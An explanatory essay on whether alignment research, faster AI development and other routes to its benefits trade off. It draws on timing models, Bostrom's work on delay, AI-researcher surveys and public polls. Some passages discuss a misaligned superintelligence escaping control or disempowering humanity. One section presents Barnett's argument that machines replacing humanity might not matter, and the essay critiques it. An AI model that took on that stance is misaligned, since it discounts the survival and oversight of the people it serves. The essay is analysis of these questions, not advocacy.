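# Alignment research, faster AI and the benefits at stake: when one can replace the other, and when delay or speed improves the odds

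## What is being traded: safety, speed and other routes to the same benefits

Alignment research is work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what people intend. Capabilities research is work to make them able to do more, such as write longer programs or run experiments with less supervision. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, might end most disease and poverty, but it might also escape human control and cause a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. People who want the benefits can work on making superintelligence safe, making it arrive sooner, or reaching the same benefits by other means, such as ordinary medical research.

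The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how superintelligence might, at best, cure all diseases, restore old people to youthful health and regrow lost neurons in patients with Alzheimer's disease. It might also help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. He contrasts this with the present, in which about 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes. These benefits are conjectures about a machine that nobody has built, and Bostrom makes them conditional on the transition going well. A misaligned system might be able to cure cancer but use its abilities for something else.

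Safety and speed compete because they draw on the same people, money, time and computing power ("compute"). The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and paying customers, with an illustrative starting split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. In this model, giving more compute to safety slows progress only if the compute comes from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but every new capability still arrives on its original date.

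Companies faced this question in practice in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that slower capability gains could give alignment work and testing an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run in a month, for example at 1 percent. Both are proposals for pacing, which slows development so that safety work can keep up, unlike a pause, which stops a defined kind of development for a time. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Using the same prospectus, Tom's Hardware estimated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending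 in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent to serving customers.

### Three questions in one word

Two things are fungible when people can use one in place of the other, at some rate of exchange. Calling safety and speed fungible conflates three questions: whether inputs can move from one use to another, whether one result can replace another, and whether time gained in one place makes up for time lost elsewhere.

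Compute is the easiest resource to move between capabilities and safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also warns there that leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change, so chips are not perfectly interchangeable. In Gan's scenario, the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute behind it. A company that halves that research's share of compute, from 50 to 25 percent, therefore keeps about 71 percent of its pace at any given date and level of capability. The freed chips could raise the share for safety from 5 to 30 percent. The square root is an assumption, and if research responds more strongly to compute, the same shift would slow it more.

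Moving people from AI development to alignment research is harder than moving money. An engineer who is good at training large models may have little to offer on a theoretical alignment problem, and learning a new field takes time. A funder can redirect money in an afternoon, but must then use it to hire people and buy chips.

Moving compute or money to safety research also leaves open how much safety will result. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment, spread over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. How much safety either allocation would produce depends on how productive safety research is. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that if the research is productive, a short delay adds a lot of safety, but if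 it is weak, meeting the same limit on danger can take years.

Whether one result can replace another depends on the pair being compared. A more capable system cannot do the job of an aligned one, because capability is what makes misalignment dangerous. But a vaccine from an ordinary laboratory protects a patient as well as the same vaccine designed by a superintelligence.

Of the three, lost time is the hardest to make up. Nate Soares's *A Note About Differential Technological Development* (2022) offers a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also be done at the same time, but each takes one person 25 years and adding people doesn't speed it up. If human-level general AI is 26 years away, there is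 just enough time to finish. Research that brings the date forward by two years leaves only 24, and alignment fails even if that research also completes all 900 of the parallel person-years.

Soares uses the model to argue against a common defence of research that advances both alignment and capabilities, which is that it helps alignment more. The forum post *dual useness is a ratio* is closer to that defence. It argues that most practical alignment techniques shorten the time available but also raise the chance of success, so people should weigh the two effects rather than sort research into two categories. The disagreement depends on whether alignment requires long stretches of work that must be done in sequence. One reader objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up when many people work on it, as it does in wartime. The reply was that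 alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Nobody in the exchange measured how much of the work is sequential, and the model's numbers are invented, but it remains true that more research per year does not necessarily make up for fewer years.

Timing matters too. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how quickly to scale up a risky technology, allows for harms that become harder to mitigate as the technology spreads. In that case, a year of protective work before wide deployment is worth more than a year afterwards. But if a cure comes ten years late, faster progress afterwards won't bring back the patients who died in the meantime.

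### An example with numbers

Suppose superintelligence arrives in time with probability 60 percent and, if it does, is safe with probability 50 percent. "In time" means soon enough to secure the benefits in question, perhaps before a window of opportunity closes and they can no longer be reached, or reached at acceptable risk. Success requires both timeliness and safety, so its probability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. The table shows how several changes affect this probability.

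| Change | In time | Safe, if in time | Success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Ten points more safety | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Ten points more timeliness | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Ten points more timeliness, at a cost of five points of safety | 70% | 45% | 31.5% |
| Ten points more timeliness, at a cost of ten points of safety | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Ten points more safety, at a cost of two points of timeliness | 58% | 60% | 34.8% |

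Without side effects, adding ten points to safety raises the combined probability by one point more than adding ten points to timeliness. This is because safety starts at 50 percent and timeliness at 60, and when two probabilities are multiplied, adding a point to the smaller one increases the product more. If the starting figures were reversed, improving timeliness would be better by the same margin. This comparison assumes that ten points of each take the same effort, which isn't guaranteed.

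Safety and timeliness are complements here, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Ten more points of safety add six points of success when the probability of timely arrival is 60 percent, and nine points when it is 90 percent. One can still partly substitute for the other. Raising success from 30 to 36 percent takes either ten more points of safety or twelve more points of timeliness, so one point of safety is worth 1.2 points of timeliness. But when one factor is very low, raising the other may not be enough. If safety were 25 percent, even certain arrival in time would give only a 25 percent chance of success, less than the original 30.

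Extra speed may reduce safety, because hurried developers test less or because alignment researchers have fewer years to work. If gaining ten points of timeliness lowers safety by five points, most of the gain disappears. If it lowers safety by much more than seven points, going faster is worse than changing nothing. Extra safety can have a side effect too. If it comes from a delay that lowers timeliness by two points, the chance of success is 34.8 percent, just below the 35 percent that extra speed would give if it had no side effects. With starting figures this close, a small interaction between safety and speed can change which option is better.

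Other routes to the benefits change the calculation again. Suppose that, if superintelligence does not arrive in time, ordinary research still has a 20 percent chance of delivering the benefits, and that an AI catastrophe would end ordinary research too. The chance of success rises from 30 to 38 percent, because ordinary research succeeds in a fifth of the 40 percent of cases in which superintelligence is late. Raising the probability of safety by ten points still adds six points to the chance of success. Raising the probability of timely arrival by ten points now adds only three, because ordinary research would have delivered the benefits in some of those cases anyway. Ordinary research therefore substitutes for speed but does not change the value of safety. If its chance of delivering the benefits rose above 50 percent, which is the chance that a timely superintelligence is safe, faster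 arrival would lower the overall chance of success.

### Two kinds of risk, and whose interests count

The example treats being late as a plain failure. More careful accounts ask what goes wrong during the wait. Launch risk is the one-off probability that deploying superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Background risk accumulates each year while superintelligence is absent. Stephen McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls them step risk and state risk, terms he takes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. (Gan uses the same pair of terms differently, for dangers that both come from AI: one builds up each month that a model is in use, the other comes with each gain in capability.)

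McAleese concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as another year of alignment research reduces launch risk by more than the year adds in other risks. He roughly guesses that launch risk was 50 percent in 2022 and that each year of research would cut it by about one percentage point. The risk to humanity's survival from natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes is around 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. If these were the only other risks, delay would clearly be worthwhile. Human-made risks, such as engineered pandemics, could make the comparison close.

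The background risk in that calculation is the risk of a catastrophe for humanity. An individual's risk of dying is about 2.5 percent a year, if it is constant and the average living person has 40 years left, as Bostrom assumes. This is 25,000 times the natural risk to the species, so an argument about delay can reach almost any conclusion without specifying the background risk.

The choice between them depends largely on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so their deaths during a delay weigh heavily. An impersonal view also counts people who may come to exist, so its main concern is any event that would prevent those later lives. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation now and an illness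 that will otherwise kill. In his introduction to the online version, he says he left the impersonal analysis for later work and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The meaning of "in time" depends on the view. On the person-affecting view, it may mean within this decade for an 80-year-old and within this century for a child. On the impersonal view, a delay of fifty years might matter very little, provided that humanity survives it and can still build the AI afterwards.

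### Differential technological development

So far speed has meant the speed of one technology. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, without necessarily changing the overall pace. The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), but the practice may be ancient. In a chapter on the subject, Anders Sandberg points to the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking a city impractical.

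Bostrom doubted that bans would work. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential will probably be developed whatever governments decide, and that for something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore wanted to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

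The order of inventions can therefore matter more than their speed, though Bostrom did not say so this directly in 2002. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in thirteen. Speeding up both by five years still leaves three years of exposure, while speeding up only the defence by three years leaves none. The forum essay *Differential technological development* quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which he asks readers to attend to the relative speed of different technologies. For superintelligence, the desired order is to have a working method of alignment before building the system that needs it.

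Deciding which technologies are protective is hard. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which defends a country but may also make it readier to strike first, since it would be safe from retaliation. The founding text, *Existential Risks*, lists superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, on the grounds that it would shorten the dangerous period between nanotechnological weapons and the defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on it as protective at all, and wonders whether people call technologies protective according to whichever danger they are discussing at the time.

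There is also a case for speeding up all of science. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations use the most advanced science for defence, while the threat comes from small groups that trail by a fixed number of years. Faster science therefore widens the gap in capability. With a lag of 20 years, the leaders are about 22 percent ahead if science grows by 1 percent a year and about 49 percent ahead if it grows by 2 percent. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability improves even if science produces more weapons than safeguards, and even if AI gives small groups part of the capability they lack. But this result depends on the danger coming from groups behind the frontier. A lead over them would not protect against a misaligned superintelligence, which would be the most advanced system in existence.

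## Who gains from speed and who gains from caution: ethical arguments and surveys

The largest loss that anyone has attributed to technological delay is the lives that future people would otherwise have lived. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy, and that an advanced civilisation could use it to support an enormous number of happy lives, so those lives are lost every year that humanity has not yet spread into space.

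Bostrom estimates the loss by assuming that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. Engineers with very advanced nanotechnology might build a planet-sized computer at each star, capable of 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so these computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for each second of delay.

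Some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, so Bostrom repeats the estimate for biological humans. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives. These figures come from multiplying guesses, and Bostrom says that only their enormous size matters for the argument.

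Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks many other people do too, including those who value friendship, good character or self-expression rather than pleasure, provided they count each life fully however many others there are and give later lives the same weight as earlier ones.

### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

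Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first, despite this case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today can speed up or slow down technology by years or decades at most. A delay therefore shortens a very long future only slightly, whereas an existential catastrophe, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, removes nearly all of it.

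Bostrom calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth one percent of that time, or 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one chance in 100 million.

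That threshold is very low, but it applies only if the delay doesn't create other risks. Even the small risk of extinction from natural disasters is 1 in 100,000 over ten years, a thousand times the reduction needed to make up for the lost decade. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk could therefore favour speed if the background risk to humanity were high enough.

The argument also depends on giving the distant future nearly full weight. Bostrom says that the case against waste still holds with some discounting of later benefits, but discounting greatly changes how much delay a cut in risk is worth. At a rate of 1 percent a year, if survival is otherwise almost certain, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years. Many philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later, but anyone who accepts it cannot use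 Bostrom's 10-million-year figure.

According to a reference entry also titled *Astronomical waste*, writers now typically use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing so badly. That loss is a reason for caution, whereas the loss Bostrom originally meant, from expanding late, is a reason for speed. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer meaning.

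### The case for speed if only existing people count

The same 2003 paper begins to make a person-affecting case for speed. Bostrom explains that hardly any future people count on this view, because a decision with large effects on the future also changes who meets whom and which children they have. Such a decision usually brings different people into existence rather than making any particular future person better or worse off.

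If no one alive when Bostrom wrote will live to see the distant future, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of those six billion people. Bostrom compares the size of this loss to that of poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

He then considers the possibility that some people alive today will survive to enjoy immensely long and good lives. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent, given how badly people forecast technology. Even a small chance of billions of years of excellent life could dominate the calculation, unless extra life and greater mental powers quickly lose their value. In that case, the people alive now must survive, not just humanity. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the danger of catastrophe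 against the danger that people alive now will die of old age before such lives become possible.

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies this to AI, in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He starts from the 170,000 deaths a day. He also objects to comparing AI development to Russian roulette, because a player who puts down the gun goes on living, whereas people who forgo superintelligence still grow old.

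The daily toll adds up to about 62 million deaths a year, which is an upper limit on the number of deaths a year's delay could cause. To prevent that many, superintelligence would have to be safe, and its treatments would have to work, reach patients everywhere and arrive without long trials of their own. If it had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, the estimate of deaths avoided would have to fall by at least a fifth, before counting the people the catastrophe would kill. Even a small fraction of 62 million is a very large number of people, so the argument is worth answering.

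### Would it matter if AI replaced humanity?

Supporters of delay could answer that future generations outweigh all these deaths. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks this answer is less utilitarian than it looks. He criticizes an argument common among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The argument combines Bostrom's claim about existential risk with the claim that delaying AI gives safety research time to lower that risk.

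Barnett accepts the argument when applied to an asteroid, which would leave nobody to build a future. He rejects it for AI because machines that killed or disempowered humanity might go on to settle the galaxy and live worthwhile lives. He argues that an impartial utilitarian shouldn't care whether those enjoying the future are humans or machines. He compares machines replacing humanity to one human generation replacing another, which also ends with everyone in the older group dead.

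He allows that a utilitarian could still defend delay, for example by showing that the machines would not be conscious, would care less about well-being or would cause great suffering, but he complains that people rarely make this case. Without it, he says, they are relying on a preference for the human species as a category. If we leave out future generations, the interests of living people become the main consideration. He thinks those interests favour acceleration for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 percent. Someone unusually averse to risk, or confident that the chance of extinction is above 50 percent, could reasonably disagree.

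One critic replied that Barnett had reversed the burden of proof, because the claim that a civilisation of machines would be as valuable as a human one is strong and very uncertain. Barnett answered that the uncertainty includes the possibility that such a civilisation might be better, and that people should suspend judgement.

Suspending judgement about the worth of a machine civilisation is hard when the stakes are this large, because even a small difference in expected value matters. Suppose our best estimate is that a machine civilisation would be worth 90 percent as much as a human-led one, so that a takeover would lose a tenth of the future's value. By Bostrom's billion-year calculation, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about a million years. Barnett's argument defeats the impersonal case for delay only if the expected value of the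 machine civilisation is almost exactly as high as that of the human one, or higher.

There are also reasons to expect it to be lower. A society that keeps control of AI can later decide to create conscious machines and share the future with them, but humans cannot reverse a takeover that kills them. A system willing to kill everyone for its own ends is also hard to trust with other beings' well-being. These points aren't decisive, because humans might use their control badly and have treated other animals terribly. But Barnett's claim that the two possibilities balance still needs its own argument.

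Other critics instead said that they valued human civilisation and what humans care about. Barnett asked whose values they meant, since humans disagree, and suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the preference sounds. That comparison is less damaging than he supposes, because many people do want their own culture to survive. Barnett is right that this reason for delay is not strictly utilitarian, but nobody has to be a utilitarian, and it may still be a good reason.

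It also undermines his step from future generations to the interests of living people, who care about more than their own lifespans. A grandmother may prefer to die at 88 rather than accept a one-in-ten chance that her grandchildren die with her, even if the gamble would give her more years on average. Many people without children also want humanity to continue. Since the people with these wishes exist now, a person-affecting view that counts wishes about what happens after death has to include them, but a calculation that uses only life expectancy leaves them out.

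Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also raises the problem of consent. A patient agrees to an operation, bears its risk and enjoys its benefits, whereas an AI company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom have no say over the company. Defenders of speed can reply that a ban also imposes a decision on others, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk. Even so, most moral traditions treat killing people differently from failing to find a cure for them, and here one group may receive most of the benefit while another has the most to lose.

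### The old, the sick and the poor

An example shows who those groups might be. Suppose that superintelligence launched today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years cuts this to 10 percent, or one percentage point a year, the rate McAleese guessed. The table gives each person's chance of living to see a safe superintelligence. The survival figures for the child and the frail 85-year-old are illustrative, while the figure for the average person comes from daily deaths and a world population of just over eight billion.

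| Person | Survives the ten years | Sees safe superintelligence, launch now | Sees safe superintelligence, launch in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Healthy child | 99% | 80% | 89% |
| Average person | 92% | 80% | 83% |
| Frail 85-year-old | 25% | 80% | 23% |

Waiting helps anyone with more than an 89 percent chance of surviving the decade, which would include most young and middle-aged people. It badly hurts 85-year-olds and anyone with a disease that will kill them within a few years. Two selfish people could therefore disagree about the pace of AI even if they held identical beliefs about its danger.

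The average person's result depends on how one treats ageing. Bostrom's 2026 timing model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, while 170,000 deaths a day is less than 1 percent of the population per year. The current rate is lower because most living people are still fairly young and most will die decades from now. With the constant rate, the average person's chance after a ten-year wait would be 70 percent instead of 83, and waiting would look like a mistake. The assumption therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

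Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whereas adding up everyone's chances counts the same benefit equally for a comfortable person and for someone in misery. Bostrom finds that giving more weight to the worse off favours an earlier launch. The idea has obvious appeal when applied to someone in pain with months to live, who gets nothing from a safer launch in ten years.

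But the effect depends on whether "worse off" refers to a person's condition now or to their life as a whole. A frail 85-year-old may be badly off today, yet has already had far more life than a child who would die in an AI catastrophe. Measured over whole lives, priority to the worse off gives special weight to protecting that child, but also to saving a ten-year-old with terminal cancer, who needs faster progress. So the priority view supports some sick people's claim to speed much more clearly than that of old people in general.

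Poor people have a strong claim on either measure. They die younger on average, often of diseases that richer people survive, and have less money to protect themselves against other misfortunes. Cheap medical care, abundant food or rapid economic growth would change their lives more than the lives of people who already have these things. But they would gain from speed only if these benefits reached them. If faster AI mostly enriched its owners, poor people would gain little and still share the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. Wider access to existing medicines could also help them, without any launch risk.

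All of this assumes that more years of good life are always worth having. On the "full cup" view, someone who has grown up, worked, loved and grown old has had a complete life, and further years may be pleasant but add little. This view makes death at 20 a far greater tragedy than death at 95, and it removes most of the benefit that superintelligence is supposed to offer existing people.

A ten-year-old who would otherwise live to 75 has 65 years left. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and success would give the child another 1,400 years of life, as in Bostrom's 2026 model, launching would raise the child's life expectancy even with a 95 percent risk of immediate death. If years after 90 add no value, success is worth 80 years to the child, compared with 65 without a launch, and launching is a bad gamble once the risk exceeds about 19 percent. A person already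 past 90 neither gains nor loses on this measure, so concern for others could decide the question for her.

Few people hold the view so strictly. Healthy 90-year-olds usually want to live to 91, and a life may seem complete at 90 mainly because bodies wear out by then. A milder version, in which the thousandth year of life is worth less than the fiftieth, is easier to accept. It leaves old people some reason to want faster AI while making very high risks unattractive to the young.

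### What AI researchers say they want

Philosophers can derive what people ought to prefer from assumptions about risk and lifespan, but researchers have also asked people what they prefer. The longest-running survey of AI scientists comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run it four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest wave, which respondents answered in December 2024, and appeared in September 2026.

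AI Impacts asked people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

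That split is nearly even, and it had barely changed in a year. The previous wave, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. The Decoder reported that about 35 percent of them preferred a faster pace, about 35 percent a slower one and 27 percent the current one. However, the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 percent between the two waves.

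The survey found considerable worry as well as an even split. The median respondent in the newest wave gave a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was about 18 percent. Some respondents who thought a catastrophe quite possible may still have wanted faster progress, because they expected large benefits or doubted that going slower would help. We can't tell from a survey of this kind which reason they had.

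Portfolio also reports that 72 percent of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. Since 63 percent preferred the current pace or a faster one, at least 35 percent wanted more safety research without slower AI, if the same people answered both questions. They did not treat safety research and speed as a direct trade-off, though the survey did not ask where the extra people and computing power would come from.

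These numbers may not describe the field today. Nine in ten invited researchers didn't respond, and AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the places it sampled from. Respondents also answered before the incidents and pauses of 2026. The Romanian outlet Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer survey by the trade publication Cybernews, in which nearly 40 percent of 103 AI researchers said they would slow the most advanced systems. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the survey isn't good evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

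### What the public says it wants

The American public is much less divided. In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a polling centre, surveyed 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow, according to *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast".

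Earlier polls also found that most people think AI is moving too quickly and very few want it to go faster. In a Fox News poll from January, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59 percent thought AI was moving too quickly and 6 percent too slowly. A YouGov (2026) poll in early May put these shares at 71 and 2 percent. In YouGov's next poll, at the end of that month, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents again thought the pace too quick, and only 1 percent of all respondents thought it too slow.

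People can say AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about a pause directly and found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate one on advanced AI until its safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for a pause, so its choice of questions warrants some caution, but an academic survey found similar support for regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American citizens and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next decade.

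These polls don't show that the public has weighed launch risk against the deaths that a delay would allow. A question about whether AI is moving too fast, too slow or about right mentions neither the risk nor the deaths, and people may answer with chatbots, deepfakes or their jobs in mind. In another poll that RealClearPolling describes, 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21 percent named job losses. Someone annoyed by a new data centre might still accept considerable risk for a cure for her father's dementia.

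A Quinnipiac University (2026) poll comes closer to a medical choice. It asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both, 14 percent only a human and 3 percent only the AI. Most people seem willing to use AI in medicine but want a person involved, even if the AI is more accurate. This preference is about how the benefits should arrive, and a race to superintelligence may or may not satisfy it.

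If people judged the pace of AI by their own lifespans, older people would want speed and younger people caution. Several polls show this pattern. In the same AP-NORC survey, people under 30 were more worried than those 60 and over, according to *استطلاع* in Egypt's Shorouk News. A 2025 Fox News poll found that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to support a slower pace. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a starker difference by age. Among people aged 18 to 29, 9 percent expected AI to have a positive effect and 53 percent a negative one, compared with 21 and 32 percent of those 65 and over.

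Young people may worry more about work because they have more of their careers ahead of them, so this result doesn't prove that old people are hoping for longer lives. YouGov also found the opposite pattern, with 28 percent of adults under 45 calling the pace about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults. Most people in every age group YouGov polled, including the oldest, thought AI was moving too quickly.

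These answers matter more for whether people consent to the risk than for whether a delay would make AI safer. They cannot establish the latter, which depends on alignment research and on what else happens during the delay. A company that claims to be taking a risk on humanity's behalf will find that risk harder to justify when most of the people polled want it to slow down. But these polls covered only American adults. A child in a poor country with a disease that no one can yet treat, or that child's parent, might well answer differently.

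## Models of the best time to launch

Several simple models try to work out how long a delay should last by comparing how fast it makes the launch safer with how fast it adds to other dangers. Their mathematics is similar, but their answers can differ by decades, mainly because some treat the danger of waiting as human extinction and others as the deaths of people now alive.

### Binder's model of the risk to humanity

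The only goal in a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes as "minimalist", is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with an aligned superintelligence. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk of extinction, h, each year. The model assumes that the danger ends for good if the system is aligned and that humanity dies out if it is misaligned.

The chance of success is therefore the chance that humanity survives until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the system is then aligned. Waiting lowers the chance of survival but allows more research, which raises the chance of alignment. Suppose the chance of alignment is 50 percent and another year of research would raise it to 51 percent, as McAleese guessed for 2022. That is a proportional improvement of 2 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if the risk of extinction during the year is below about 2 percent.

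McAleese also offers a rougher rule that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. The rule holds only if waiting makes AI safer.

To find the best launch date, Binder assumes that launch risk falls by the same proportion each year. If r is the rate of that fall, humanity should launch when the risk has dropped to

h / (h + r)

A higher background risk raises this threshold, so the launch comes earlier. Faster safety progress lowers it because each additional year of work achieves more.

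In the model, launching eventually is always best if the background risk never falls towards zero. Even a small constant risk will kill humanity sooner or later, so any chance of an aligned system is better than none. But this result depends on the assumption that superintelligence is the only way to escape the risk. If people could greatly reduce it by other means, such as better defences against engineered pandemics, they could wait much longer.

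In this model, alignment research could also make the world less safe. A government that fears nuclear attack may care more about its own survival than about humanity's, and its yearly risk is higher than humanity's. If r is 0.1, humanity's yearly risk of 0.1 percent gives a threshold of about 1 percent, while the government's yearly risk of 1 percent gives a threshold of about 9 percent. If researchers then published a technique that cut launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1 percent.

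### Launching now or never

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths of individuals instead of the extinction of humanity. It first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

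If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97 percent.

That figure is only the break-even point for average life expectancy. It leaves out future generations, people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, who gains and who loses, and whether anyone has agreed to the risk. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be much lower.

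The figure also depends on superintelligence defeating ageing. If success added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

One commenter on the online version of the paper pointed out that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the launch risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. The calculation then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the certain death of 97 percent horrifying, and that the 97 percent chance of killing everyone was even worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

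Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high was acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the killing would leave people with extremely unequal fates. These are good reasons to distinguish the two bargains, but a calculation of life expectancy can't take them into account, so the commenter's example still shows how little the 97 percent figure can justify.

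Other commenters objected that some outcomes would be worse than death. For example, a small group might use an aligned superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's calculation counts a catastrophe as zero years of life. If a failed launch instead led to 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the break-even risk would fall from 97 to about 49 percent. Bostrom also points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, though whether this makes a launch more attractive depends on how the survivors would live.

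### How long to wait

Once people can choose the launch date, they have to weigh the safety progress from each year of waiting against that year's deaths. Bostrom's model sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 (2.5 percent) before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a proportion g each year. The equivalent continuous rate is r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 percent a year gives r ≈ 0.105.

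If the launch comes after t years, an average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the expected number of years before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest where the slope of E(t) is zero, which happens when

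p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The left side is the launch risk after t years, so the right side is the risk at which to launch. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the starting risk is already at or below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

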